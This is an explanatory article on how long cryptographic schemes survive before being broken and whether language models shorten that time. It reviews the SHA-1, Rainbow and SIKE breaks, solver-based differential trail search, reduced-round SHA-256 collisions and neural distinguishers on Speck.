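# AI-assisted cryptanalysis and the time between a cryptographic scheme's proposal and its break

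## What it means to break a cryptographic scheme

Cryptanalysis is the search for attacks on cryptographic schemes, the algorithms that keep data secret and show who sent it. Designers publish a scheme, other cryptographers try to break it, and a result can take from a few months to several decades. In 2026 researchers began to publish attacks that language models had found. This raises the question of whether AI systems shorten the time between a scheme's proposal and a practical break. A practical break is an attack that someone can run on available computers and that visibly succeeds, for example by recovering a key.

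Cryptographers build larger systems on basic algorithms called primitives, such as ciphers and signature schemes. Breaking a primitive affects every system built on it at once. As Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) point out in *CryptanalysisBench*, a break can also undo the security of past systems, because someone who stored encrypted traffic years ago may now be able to read it.

Replacing a scheme is also slow. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised the cipher AES in 2001 to replace an older cipher, Triple DES, but disallowed Triple DES only in 2024. Barker, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility*, put that transition at 23 years. If breaks start to come faster and replacements don't, users will rely on broken schemes for longer.

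Security proofs generally rest on unproven assumptions, so trust in a cryptographic scheme comes mostly from failed attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), in a joint statement about weaknesses in cryptography now in use, wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them."

### Primitives and the ways they fail

A symmetric cipher encrypts and decrypts with the same secret key, so both parties must hold it. AES is a block cipher, which means it encrypts data in fixed-size blocks. It puts each block through 10, 12 or 14 rounds of the same simple step, depending on the key length.

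A hash function turns a message of any length into a short digest without using a key. Other schemes use that digest in place of the message.

A signature scheme gives each user a private key for signing and a public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Public-key encryption lets anyone encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. It is usually used to send a fresh key for a symmetric cipher.

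The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), describes symmetric ciphers as deliberately messy and hard to untangle. A public-key scheme can't be built that way, because it needs a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and hard to reverse without a trapdoor known only to the key's owner. People have found only a handful of such problems. An attacker can try to exploit the same structure that makes the scheme work.

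Cryptographers define "broken" through security games, in which a challenger holds the secrets and an attacker may ask for certain things, such as encryptions of messages of their choice. The attacker wins by meeting a condition fixed in advance. In the standard game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, gets back an encryption of one of them, and has to say which. Guessing wins half the time, so an attack counts only if it does clearly better. A stricter version also lets the attacker ask for decryptions of any ciphertext except the one they were given. For signatures, the attacker gets signatures on messages of their choice and must then produce a valid signature on a new message. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the rules for its post-quantum competition, uses these games and allows the attacker up to 2^64 decryptions or signatures, deliberately more than any real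 attacker would get.

Attacks differ in what they deliver:

- Key recovery finds the secret key or an equivalent of it, and with the key the attacker can do everything the owner can.
- A forgery is a valid signature, or a valid authentication tag, that the owner never made. It can be much cheaper than finding the key.
- A collision is a pair of different messages with the same digest. A signature on one of them is then valid for the other.
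- A distinguisher tells a scheme's output or public key from random data.

A set of k digests contains about k²/2 pairs, so a collision between n-bit digests becomes likely when k is near 2^(n/2). Designers therefore expected SHA-1, a hash function with a 160-bit digest, to give only 80 bits of protection against collisions.

A distinguisher is often the first sign of a problem with a scheme, but it is easy to read too much into one. As Saarinen (2026) notes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, his slides on the year's results, a distinguisher does not directly let anyone decrypt.

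All of these concern design flaws, which are weaknesses in the algorithm itself and so affect even programs that implement it correctly. An implementation flaw is a mistake in one program, and correcting that program removes it.

### What an attack costs

A scheme's security level is the estimated work of the best known attack, written as a power of two, so 128 bits of security means about 2^128 operations. The security level can differ from the key's length. An RSA key of 3,072 bits gives roughly 128 bits of security, according to Barker and colleagues, because the known attacks on RSA take far less work than trying every key.

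A small change in the exponent greatly changes the work an attack requires. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reduces the estimated work of recovering a key from the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38 operations. This is a reduction by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. On a machine that does a billion operations a second, 2^64 operations take about 585 years and 2^38 take under five minutes.

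The five minutes shouldn't be taken literally, because one "operation" in an attack may be a great many machine instructions. Green puts the actual running time on a weakened HAWK challenge at a few hours. Testing a single AES key also takes many smaller steps. NIST estimates that a search for a 128-bit key takes 2^143 elementary logic gates, or about 33,000 for each of the 2^128 keys.

Estimates of the work needed to break a scheme can be imprecise. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, quotes an estimate from the documentation of Kyber, a post-quantum encryption scheme, that breaking its smallest version should take 2^151 gates, with an uncertainty factor of up to 2^16 in either direction. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 2^135 to 2^167, a range that extends below the 2^143 gates the scheme was supposed to exceed.

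A theoretical attack takes less work than the designers claimed a break would need, but still far too much to carry out. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack needing 2^90 operations against a scheme with a claimed security level of 128 bits. Cryptographers take such a result seriously because it shows that the designers missed something and that the next attack may take less work, though it doesn't yet put anyone's data at risk. Some attacks are also impractical because they need impossible amounts of memory or more encrypted data than any real system would produce.

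Breaks also differ in how the attack's work grows with key size. Suppose the best attack on a key of size n takes 2^n operations, and a new one takes 2^(n/2). The growth is still exponential, and doubling the key size restores the old security but makes the scheme slower. If the new attack takes n³ operations instead, doubling the key size multiplies the work by only eight, and no usable key is long enough. This growth rate is the attack's asymptotic complexity. Its concrete complexity is the number of operations it takes at the key sizes people use, and an attack can improve one without improving the other.

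The HAWK attack roughly halves the exponent, which would reduce 64 to 32, but the concrete figure is 38. Growth rates leave out this difference, which can be much larger. Saarinen lists several 2026 attacks on McEliece, an encryption scheme that hides a message behind deliberate errors in a code. Some have impressive growth rates, but most of the attacks require more than 2^256 operations at the sizes in the Classic McEliece standard.

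Since full-strength schemes usually resist all known attacks, cryptanalysts measure progress on weakened versions, such as a cipher with fewer rounds or a public-key scheme with smaller keys. The difficulty of an attack doesn't grow smoothly as the scheme gets stronger. Fluri and colleagues put the best attacks on AES cut to five, six and seven rounds at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 steps, so two extra rounds turn an attack a student could run into one that is infeasible. A technique that works on a reduced version may also be no help against the full one.

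These studies do give an idea of the security margin, the number of rounds in the design beyond those attackers can reach. In *Cryptographic Competitions*, Bernstein (2024) estimates that Serpent, a rival of AES, needed only 12 of its 32 rounds to reach 128 bits of security, while AES needs 8 of its 10 or more. He says Serpent lost the competition because people thought it was too slow.

### The stages between proposal and break

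Breaking a scheme in practice takes several stages. Someone competent has to examine the scheme, find a weakness, and develop it into an attack with definite steps and an estimate of the computing resources it needs. Somebody then has to implement the attack as a working program, and other people have to check it. AI could speed up any one of these stages without speeding up the others, so the claim that "AI makes cryptanalysis faster" means little unless it specifies the stage.

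The first stage may be the biggest source of delay. Bernstein writes in his 2024 survey that an attack may take years to appear because it needs a long chain of ideas, each building on the last. He thinks a simpler explanation is that few people are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis, and they have a huge number of proposals to examine. A scheme that has stayed unbroken for a decade may therefore be strong, or it may have had little scrutiny.

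Finding a weakness usually starts when an expert notices that part of a scheme resembles something already broken. One cryptanalyst adapts an attack on an old function to a similar one, and another extends it.

Cryptanalysts can see that a scheme is in danger well before they have an attack. Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992 and conjectured that finding a collision would take 2^64 operations. Cryptanalysts warned early on that their techniques would probably produce collisions, but the public break came 12 years after MD5's publication.

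MD5 also shows that the date of a public break can miss attacks developed in secret. In 2012 researchers learned that the Flame malware had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010, using a variant of the attack that had not been seen in public. Bernstein argues that an algorithm broken after many years "was never secure" in the meantime. The time between proposal and public break is the longest the weakness can have stayed hidden from everyone, and some attackers may have found it sooner.

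Implementing an attack is a separate difficulty, and an important one for language models. Fluri and colleagues found that, on the schemes their five models failed to break, the models had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time or budget before they had a working program.

An attack is easier to check if it runs, because, as Green notes, anyone can be sent the code and watch it recover a key. If the attack exists only on paper, an expert has to follow the whole argument. Green regards this as the new bottleneck, since models are even better at producing results that only look real than at producing real ones. Anthropic reports that its model took about a week to find an improved attack on reduced-round AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident in it. The researchers weren't cryptographers, so specialists might have been faster.

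### Competitions as a testing ground

For major standards, NIST tries to have schemes attacked before anyone depends on them. It invites proposals from around the world, publishes them for cryptanalysts to attack, and drops candidates over several rounds. A post-quantum entry had to include a full specification, the expected security strength and an analysis of known attacks (NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation*), which saves attackers much of the preliminary work.

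| Process | Years | Candidates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 1997–2000 | 15 block ciphers | Rijndael, now called AES |
| SHA-3 | 2008–2012 | 51 hash functions | Keccak, now SHA-3 |
| Lightweight | 2019–2023 | 56 ciphers for small devices | Ascon |
| Post-quantum | 2016 onwards | 69 schemes in the first round | Four chosen after round three; work continues |

Post-quantum schemes run on ordinary computers and are meant to resist quantum ones. After cryptanalysts cast doubt on SHA-1 in 2005, the security community urged NIST to hold another competition, which became the SHA-3 contest.

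Bernstein suggests treating each proposal as having a probability p(M) of a public break within M months. Five of the 15 AES candidates were broken within a year, so p(12) is about one third, though he admits the sample is tiny.

His 2023 paper uses a better set, the 69 first-round post-quantum schemes. He counts a scheme as broken if the smallest version offered is known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key. By November 2023, 33 of the schemes, or 48%, were broken by this definition. Cryptanalysts broke 21 during the first round and 12 of the remaining 48 later.

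Not all 33 breaks are practical. For 13 of them, the evidence is an estimate of the attack's complexity, ranging from 2^35 to 2^121, and attacks near the upper end are purely theoretical. Demonstrated attacks broke nearly all of the other 20 schemes. The share of schemes with practical breaks is therefore closer to 30% than 48%, which is still high for designs by professionals.

NIST advanced 28 of the 48 surviving schemes to its second round. Cryptanalysts have since broken 10 of those 28, but only 2 of the 20 that NIST did not advance. This is probably because cryptanalysts focused on the schemes that advanced, rather than because NIST chose weaker ones. If so, some of the 18 unbroken schemes that did not advance have survived because nobody has spent much time on them. These counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

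Competitions also end on a schedule, whether or not cryptanalysts have finished attacking the candidates. Final comments on the five AES finalists were due nine months after NIST named them. eSTREAM, a European competition for stream ciphers, included F-FCSR in its final selection and removed it five months later, after researchers found a very efficient break.

### Two uses of machine learning

Saarinen distinguishes two ways of attacking a scheme that people call "AI". In machine-learning cryptanalysis, researchers train a model directly on samples of plaintexts, ciphertexts or keys, then test whether it can recover a key or tell the scheme's output from random data. His examples include a network that Aron Gohr trained in 2019 on the small cipher Speck. AI cryptanalysis, in his usage, means using language models and related methods to analyse the scheme's algorithm and to discover and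 implement attacks on it, as in the HAWK result.

A trained network may distinguish ciphertexts very well, but researchers have to study it further to find out what weakness it has learned to detect. A language model produces an argument or a program, much like a human cryptanalyst's, that other people can test without access to the model.

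## How schemes fell before language models: SHA-1, Rainbow and SIKE

Cryptanalysts broke the hash function SHA-1, the signature scheme Rainbow and the encryption scheme SIKE without help from language models, and the dates of all three breaks and the computation they required are well documented. SHA-1 weakened over 12 years before anyone produced a collision. Rainbow lost some of its security in 2020, and its smallest parameter set lost nearly all of its security in 2022. No one had published a serious attack on SIKE before the paper that broke it completely.

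### SHA-1: twelve years from theory to collision

NIST issued SHA-1 in 1995. The hash function processes a message in 512-bit blocks. It splits each block into 16 words, expands these to 80 by a fixed rule, and mixes them one at a time into a 160-bit internal state.

To find a collision, an attacker looks for two messages whose differences cancel out by the last step. A changed bit in one word disturbs the state, and changes in the next five words can cancel that disturbance. Each correction works only some of the time, so the attacker wants as few disturbances as possible. This is difficult because the attacker chooses only 16 of the 80 words, and the expansion rule determines the other 64.

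Cryptanalysts had looked for patterns of disturbances that met three conditions, which seemed necessary for a SHA-1 collision. Some had found ways to relax individual conditions, but their patterns for the full 80 steps still had too many disturbances to beat the expected 2^80 operations. In *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) dropped all three conditions and found patterns with far fewer disturbances. This made the first 16 steps very complicated, but the attacker controls the message directly in those steps and can correct the resulting problems. The attack uses two message blocks, and the second cancels a small difference left by the first. They estimated that it would take fewer than 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than 2^80.

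Nobody could run 2^69 operations in 2005, so Wang and colleagues tested their method on SHA-1 cut to 58 steps, where they found real collisions with fewer than 2^33 operations. Other teams then found collisions for versions with more steps. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports that a collision took 2^35 operations for 64 steps, 2^44 for 70 and 2^57.7 for 75. Each extra step added about two to the exponent on average, so people could see that a collision for the full function was becoming feasible.

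| Year | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | NIST issues SHA-1 | 2^80 by generic search |
| 2005 | First attack on all 80 steps | Under 2^69, estimated |
| 2013 | Improved attack by Marc Stevens | 2^61, estimated |
| 2015 | Collision from a starting state of the attackers' choice | 2^57.5, run in 10 days on 64 graphics processors |
| 2017 | First collision in the real function | 2^63.1, about $110,000 |
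| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4, about $75,000 |

The team behind the 2017 SHA-1 collision found it on 15 January (Karpman, *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, 2018). It had spent two years developing the technique (The Register, *'First ever' SHA-1 hash collision calculated*, 2017). The computation took 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

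It also took over four times as much work as the 2^61 estimate it was based on. Graphics processors ran the attack less efficiently than the estimate assumed, and so did a computation split across several data centres. The second block was also much harder to construct than the literature had suggested. At one point the researchers faced a system of equations with no solution, which could have ended the project. (Researchers have since used automated solvers for some of this kind of work.)

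Schneier (2005), in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, expected working software to uncover both hidden problems and hidden improvements. The improvements came in 2020, when Leurent and Peyrin, in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, ran a chosen-prefix collision attack, in which the two messages can begin with any texts the attacker chooses. The 2017 attack required both files to begin identically. Choosing the beginnings freely is far more dangerous because they can contain two different people's names, and Leurent and Peyrin used this to impersonate a user of the PGP encryption software. They also made ordinary collisions cheaper. Schneier (2020), in *New SHA-1 Attack*, quotes their figure of $11,000 in rented computing, about a tenth of the $110,000 that TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* gives for the 2017 collision.

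The forecasts of these costs were quite accurate. In 2012 Schneier estimated that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. After the 2015 result, Stevens and others lowered the estimate to between $75,000 and $120,000, and the actual 2017 cost fell within that range.

NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011, but it was still in wide use in 2017. Stevens and colleagues attribute this largely to nobody having been able to produce a collision. The lower cost estimate of 2015 had a quicker effect than the theoretical attacks. The industry group that sets rules for web certificates almost immediately withdrew a proposal to keep issuing them with SHA-1.

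### Rainbow: a weakening that its designers found reassuring

Ding and Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. Its public key is a list of quadratic polynomials in many variables. To sign a message, the key's owner finds values for the variables that make the polynomials output the message's digest. Anyone can check the signature by substituting those values into the polynomials. Finding such values is hard in general, and cryptographers believe it is hard for quantum computers too.

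The owner can solve the equations because they know a secret set of inputs, called the oil space, on which every equation gives zero. Rainbow takes this structure from an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. If the owner starts from a random input and adds an unknown member of the oil space, the quadratic terms in the unknown part disappear, leaving linear equations that are easy to solve.

Patarin proposed Oil and Vinegar in 1997, and Kipnis and Shamir soon broke it. Cryptographers repaired it by adding variables, but the repaired scheme, UOV, was less efficient. Rainbow stacks two layers of UOV to regain some of the lost efficiency. Beullens points out in *Improved cryptanalysis of UOV and Rainbow* that Rainbow's extra complexity also opened new ways to attack it.

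Cryptanalysts found several of these ways by 2008, then published no new attacks for more than a decade. Beullens credits the NIST competition with reviving interest. During the competition's second round, other researchers made the existing attacks more efficient, and the Rainbow team responded by raising the scheme's parameters slightly.

In October 2020, Beullens announced two new attacks on Rainbow in a post to NIST's public forum (*ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT*, 2020). The better one cut the security of Rainbow's three sizes by 20, 40 and 55 bits. It uses MinRank, the problem of finding a combination of given matrices that has unusually low rank. Rainbow's designers knew in 2005 that MinRank attacks applied to their scheme, but Beullens found another MinRank problem in the public keys that everyone had missed for 15 years.

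His attack still needed about 2^127 elementary logic gates for the smallest size, so nobody could run it, but NIST's target was at least 2^143. The Rainbow Team replied in December. Its *Response to Recent Paper by Ward Beullens* (2020) accepts the attacks as sound but adds the work of moving data in and out of memory, which raises the figure to 2^152, above NIST's target. The team noted that the attacks still took exponential time and wrote that it was now "more confident that Rainbow will stay secure than before."

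This position was defensible, because Rainbow had so far lost only part of its margin under the concentrated attention that critics had warned might destroy it. Other submissions also cited the memory an attack would need when their gate counts looked low.

Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, recovered a secret key for the smallest second-round version of Rainbow in 53 hours on average. The attack uses a random guess to derive linear equations from the scheme's quadratic ones. About one guess in 15 is good, meaning that a member of the secret space satisfies the linear equations. The attacker can then use these equations to eliminate about two thirds of the 96 variables. This leaves 63 quadratic equations in 31 variables, which a laptop solves in about three and a half hours. A solution lets the attacker remove Rainbow's outer layer and then break the inner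 one with Kipnis and Shamir's older attack.

| Version | Target strength | Best earlier attack | 2022 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | AES-128 | 2^123 | 2^61 |
| Second round | AES-192 | 2^151 | 2^131 |
| Second round | AES-256 | 2^191 | 2^164 |
| Third round | AES-128 | 2^127 | 2^69 |
| Third round | AES-192 | 2^177 | 2^157 |
| Third round | AES-256 | 2^226 | 2^206 |

The attack breaks Rainbow only at the smallest sizes. At larger sizes it weakens the scheme, and it lets an attacker forge signatures but not recover the key. Even the smallest third-round version takes about 256 times as much work to break as the one Beullens broke, which is a year and a half on the same laptop or a couple of days on a few hundred of them.

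The 2020 paper contributed to the 2022 break through its simpler description of Rainbow, rather than through a steady reduction in the computation the attacks required. Beullens hoped the description would make Rainbow "more approachable for cryptanalysts." The 2022 attack uses it, and at level 1 doesn't need the MinRank attack. The Rainbow team had read the same description and took it as a sign that unknown attacks were unlikely.

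### SIKE: eleven years, then ten minutes

SIKE is built on SIDH, a method Jao and De Feo proposed in 2011 for two people to agree on a shared key. It uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, maps between these curves that preserve addition. Each person's secret key is an isogeny from a public starting curve, and their public key includes the curve where that isogeny ends. Nobody knows an efficient way to find the isogeny from the two curves alone.

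For the two people to arrive at the same key in SIDH, however, each must also publish where their secret isogeny sends two particular points, and this extra information made the scheme insecure.

Some earlier results had hinted at this. In 2016 Galbraith, Petit, Shani and Ti showed that an attacker could send someone manipulated points, watch whether the key exchange succeeded, and gradually recover a key that the victim reused. A standard technique blocks that attack, and SIKE was designed to allow long-term keys. Other researchers later used the points to attack versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters, which SIKE didn't have. In slides about their own attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) list these results alongside the best generic attack, whose running time grows as the fourth root of p, the prime that sets the scheme's size. For the smallest version of SIKE, with a 434-bit prime, that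 is around 2^108 steps.

On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition. On 30 July a user of NIST's forum, Doge Protocol (2022), posted a link in *Key recovery attack on SIDH* to a paper that broke SIKE. In that paper, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru recovered a key for the smallest version in 62 minutes on a single processor core. The time later fell to about 10 minutes, mainly because the mathematical software they used got faster.

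The attack recovers the secret isogeny in small pieces. For each piece, the attacker guesses its value, uses the guess and the published points to construct a map from a pair of elliptic curves, and computes where the map ends. A theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997 implies that if the guess is correct, the map ends at another pair of curves. Otherwise it almost always ends at a different kind of object, with only about a 10/p chance of ending at a pair by accident. The attacker can therefore confirm each piece before moving on to the next.

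Larger keys didn't stop the attack. It broke the largest version of SIKE, which was supposed to be as secure as AES with a 256-bit key, in three and a quarter hours, about 20 times as long as the smallest version took. Other researchers soon made the attack faster and extended it to every choice of starting curve. The attack didn't affect schemes such as CSIDH and SQIsign, which don't publish the extra points.

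SIKE stood until someone who knew both the scheme and Kani's theorem saw the connection between them. The theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, and the final attack ran on one core, so computing power did not cause the delay. A system trained on most of the mathematical literature might plausibly save years in finding such connections, although SIKE alone can't show whether one would have found this one.

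More than one group was getting close by 2022. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* presents the same idea, discovered independently, in a more direct form. The two groups were connected through Luciano Maino, a member of the second, who had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas.

### Does an early weakening predict a collapse?

In his 2005 post, Schneier repeats a saying that he had heard came from inside the US National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." In one sense this is almost true by definition, because once a correct attack is public, the best known attack can only stay the same or improve. But estimates of how hard an attack is to carry out can still rise, as they did when Stevens and colleagues ran the SHA-1 attack and when the Rainbow team started counting memory.

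The saying also leaves out how fast attacks improve and whether they ever become practical. AES shows that they don't have to. The attacks on five and six rounds that Fluri and colleagues list both date from 2024, so cryptanalysts were still making progress more than 20 years after NIST chose the cipher. But the nontrivial attacks in their list reach only seven of the ten rounds, and the seven-round attack dates from 2016. The 2026 result by Anthropic's model improved the seven-round attack but does not apply to the full cipher.

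Present-80, a small cipher for cheap devices, looks much closer to being broken, since the best attack covers 29 of its 31 rounds. But that attack takes about 2^79 steps, hardly better than trying all 2^80 keys, and it needs the encryption of nearly every possible block. There is still no practical attack on Present, even though the number of rounds alone would suggest that it will fall soon.

UOV is a better comparison for Rainbow, because the two schemes share most of their structure. The attacks in Beullens's 2020 paper weakened both, yet in 2022 he wrote that UOV, with properly chosen parameters, had withstood all cryptanalysis since 1999. If Rainbow had also survived, the 2020 attacks would now be a minor detail in the history of both schemes. People mostly remember early attacks on schemes that were later broken, so a collection of famous breaks makes early weakening look like a better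 predictor of a break than it is.

A proper test of whether weakening predicts a break would list every scheme when it was first weakened and follow them all forward. Bernstein's 2023 count of post-quantum submissions, which found 33 of 69 broken, was made for a different purpose. It records whether a scheme was broken by a certain date, so Rainbow and SIKE each count once, although Rainbow gave a warning and SIKE gave almost none. It does show that weakened schemes without a demonstrated break are common, since 13 of the 33 breaks rest only on estimates of the computation needed. Some of those 13 schemes may yet be broken in practice. Others may never be, simply because NIST dropped them and nobody has a reason to improve the attacks. That would make weakening look like a worse predictor than it is, so the bias runs in both directions.

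The proportions also depend on what counts as broken. Fluri and colleagues sorted 183 candidates from four NIST competitions, leaving out all the winners except AES, and found known practical attacks on 47, or about a quarter. All but SIKE, which they also gave to language models as a test, went out in the first two rounds. Rainbow, a third-round finalist, isn't among the 47, probably because Beullens ran his attack only on the second-round parameters. Rainbow clearly counts as broken under Bernstein's looser definition.

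Selection by NIST was not much protection either. NIST advanced 28 schemes to the second round, and 10 of them, including Rainbow and SIKE, have been broken. Rainbow's designers had about 15 months between the first serious loss of security and the practical break. SIKE's users would have had no time to replace it, because the same paper presented both the theoretical attack and the working program.

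## Automated solvers and trained neural networks

The 2005 attack on SHA-1 depended on a pattern of differences that Wang and colleagues had built by hand. At first nobody else could construct new patterns for SHA-1, but a year later a program could do it. Cryptanalysts have since given more of this work to search programs and general-purpose solvers. From 2019 they also trained neural networks to detect weaknesses in a cipher's output.

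### Searching for differential trails

In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker picks two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and tracks how the difference changes as the cipher or hash function processes them. A differential trail specifies the difference after every step. Some operations change a difference predictably, while others produce the specified difference only with some probability. The probability of the whole trail is roughly the product of these probabilities. If a trail passes through 14 operations that each produce the specified difference with probability 2^-4.68, about one pair of inputs in 2^65.5 will follow it.

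A difference can spread in many ways at every step, so there are far too many trails to list. Many are also impossible to follow, because a condition at one step conflicts with a condition at the next. An attacker therefore has to search for a trail that is probable and that some pair of messages can follow.

In 2006 De Cannière and Rechberger, in *Finding SHA-1 Characteristics*, automated the hardest part of this search, which Wang and colleagues had done by hand. The attacker has little control over the later steps of SHA-1, so the trail there should contain few differences. Cryptanalysts could already find such trails by treating the hash function as if it were linear. The hardest part is the first 16 steps, where the trail can be more complicated but must end in exactly the difference that the later part starts from.

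The program starts with the early steps mostly undecided. It picks an undecided bit at random, requires the two messages to agree there, and works out the consequences for other bits. It repeats this until every bit is settled, and starts again if it hits a contradiction. A search took between a few hundred and several hundred thousand attempts. The program then adds more conditions wherever they reduce the computation the attack needs.

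With this tool De Cannière and Rechberger found a collision for 64 of SHA-1's 80 steps, when the published record was 58. They estimated that the attack took about 2^35 evaluations of the hash function's core, or 18 hours on their PC. Automation was particularly useful for the second message block, whose trail depends on the messages found for the first. Someone working by hand would have had to stop mid-attack to construct a new trail. The researchers still had to choose the message difference and decide which part of the trail to optimise first.

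Mouha, Wang and colleagues, in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, replaced the specialised search program in 2011 with software that businesses use for optimisation. They give each byte a variable that equals 1 if the two inputs differ there and 0 if they agree. Each operation in the cipher then becomes a few inequalities. When a cipher combines two bytes by XOR, for example, a difference can't appear in just one of the three bytes involved. If x₁ and x₂ stand for the inputs, y for the output and d for a helper variable that is also 0 or 1, this gives:

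x₁ + x₂ + y ≥ 2d, with d ≥ x₁, d ≥ x₂ and d ≥ y.

The solver searches for the minimum number of "active" S-boxes in a trail. An S-box is a small lookup table that makes the cipher nonlinear, and it is active when its input contains a difference. Each active S-box lowers the trail's probability, so a large minimum proves that no high-probability trail exists.

Mouha and colleagues tried this on Enocoro-128v2, a stream cipher that mixes its key over 96 rounds before producing output. They used the solver to show, in 53 seconds, that any trail across 38 rounds has at least 14 active S-boxes. Each active S-box multiplies the trail's probability by at most 2^-4.68, so a trail works for at most one pair in 2^65.5, which is more pairs than the cipher's 64-bit starting value allows. They also used the solver to confirm, in under half a second, the AES designers' theorem that a four-round trail has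 at least 25 active S-boxes.

Other cryptanalysts had already shown that Enocoro resists these attacks, so the advance was that the proof took little work. Mouha and colleagues estimate that a programmer with minimal experience could set up the problem for a typical cipher in half an hour. The setup can still greatly affect the running time. For 72 rounds of Enocoro, requiring fewer variables to be whole numbers cut the time from four days to 1.6 hours. The same change made the 38-round calculation slower, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

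### Collisions in reduced SHA-2

SHA-256, the most widely used member of the SHA-2 family, has 64 steps and a more complicated design than SHA-1. A specialised search tool produced a 27-step collision in 2011. By 2013 an improved version had reached 28 steps in practice and 31 in theory. The record then stayed at 31 steps for more than a decade. This may be partly because the developers never released their tool. The public tools for SHA-1 were little help, because differential trails for SHA-2 run into contradictions much more often.

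In 2023 researchers rebuilt the search around a SAT solver and published their code. A SAT solver is a general program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. With it they found a better 31-step trail, which cut the attack's estimated work from 2^65.5 to 2^49.8. The attack still needed a table of about 2^48 entries, which was too large to be practical.

*The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed this obstacle by changing how the attack matches its two message blocks. This reduced the table to about 2^20 entries, and the attack found a collision in 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. The paper divides a SHA-2 attack into three tasks: choosing which message words will carry differences, finding a trail that makes the differences cancel, and finding messages that follow the trail. Solvers had improved the trail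 in 2023, but the 2024 advance came from people rethinking how to find the messages.

| Year | Steps of SHA-256 (out of 64) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 27 | Practical |
| 2013 | 28 | Practical |
| 2013 | 31 | 2^65.5, estimated |
| 2023 | 31 | 2^49.8, estimated |
| 2024 | 31 | 1.2 hours on 64 threads |
| 2026 | 35 | Practical |
| 2026 | 36 | 2^58.1, estimated |
| 2026 | 38 | 2^104.3, estimated |

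People also had to check and repair the solver's output. When the 2023 team first looked for a 31-step trail in SHA-512, the 80-step version of SHA-2, the solver returned one that no messages could follow. The team had to reopen part of the trail and add conditions before the solver found a valid one.

Researchers chose the message words by hand until 2026. In *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) concluded that getting past 31 steps required a new choice of message words. They automated that choice, made the solver's model of the hash function more accurate, and reached 37 steps.

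Automation does not seem to explain the whole jump, because a second team also reached 37 steps that year by a different route. In *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the choice of message words from earlier attacks in which the attacker may also choose the hash function's starting state. They used a solver only to find the trails. Their method also gave practical collisions for 35 steps.

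A follow-up paper, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extended the theoretical attack on SHA-256 to 38 steps. It also lowered the estimated work for 36 steps to 2^58.1, less than the 2017 SHA-1 collision took. For SHA-512, it reached 39 of the 80 steps with 2^178 work, compared with 2^256 for a generic search. The full functions still have a large security margin, but the record for practical attacks on SHA-256 rose by four steps in two years, after rising by three in the previous eleven.

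### A network trained on Speck

A person must specify the kind of weakness a solver looks for, but a neural network might find one from examples alone. In *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, Gohr (2019) tried this on reduced versions of Speck-32/64, the smallest member of a cipher family that the US National Security Agency published in 2013. Speck-32/64 has 32-bit blocks, a 64-bit key and 22 rounds.

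In 2021, *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*, by Benamira, Gerault and colleagues, explained and tested this network. The network was trained on labelled pairs of ciphertexts, half from plaintexts with one fixed difference and half from random plaintexts. It learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart, which makes it a distinguisher. The classical method used for comparison relied on a table of the probability of every possible output difference. It labelled a pair as coming from the fixed difference if the pair's output difference was more likely than it would be by chance.

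| Rounds of Speck (out of 22) | Classical accuracy | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so at eight rounds a single pair gives either method little information. A small advantage can still help an attacker who has many pairs. The attacker guesses the last round's key, undoes that round, and checks whether the distinguisher now rates the results as less random. Using the network this way reduced the estimated computation needed to recover an 11-round key by a factor of 256, from 2^46 to 2^38.

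Cryptographers were surprised that a network could beat a table built from the full distribution of output differences. The network had to be using more than the difference between the two ciphertexts. One of the original experiments confirmed this by combining both ciphertexts of a pair with the same random mask, which leaves their difference unchanged. The network could still distinguish masked pairs from unmasked ones.

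Benamira and colleagues found that the network was also detecting differences from one and two rounds before the end. They then built a distinguisher without machine learning that guesses some bits of the last round's key, partly decrypts the pair, and looks up the result in a table for the previous round. For five, six and seven rounds, it matched the network's accuracy and ran faster. The network's results had therefore revealed a gap in the classical method, but cryptanalysts could fill it with familiar techniques once they knew to look for it.

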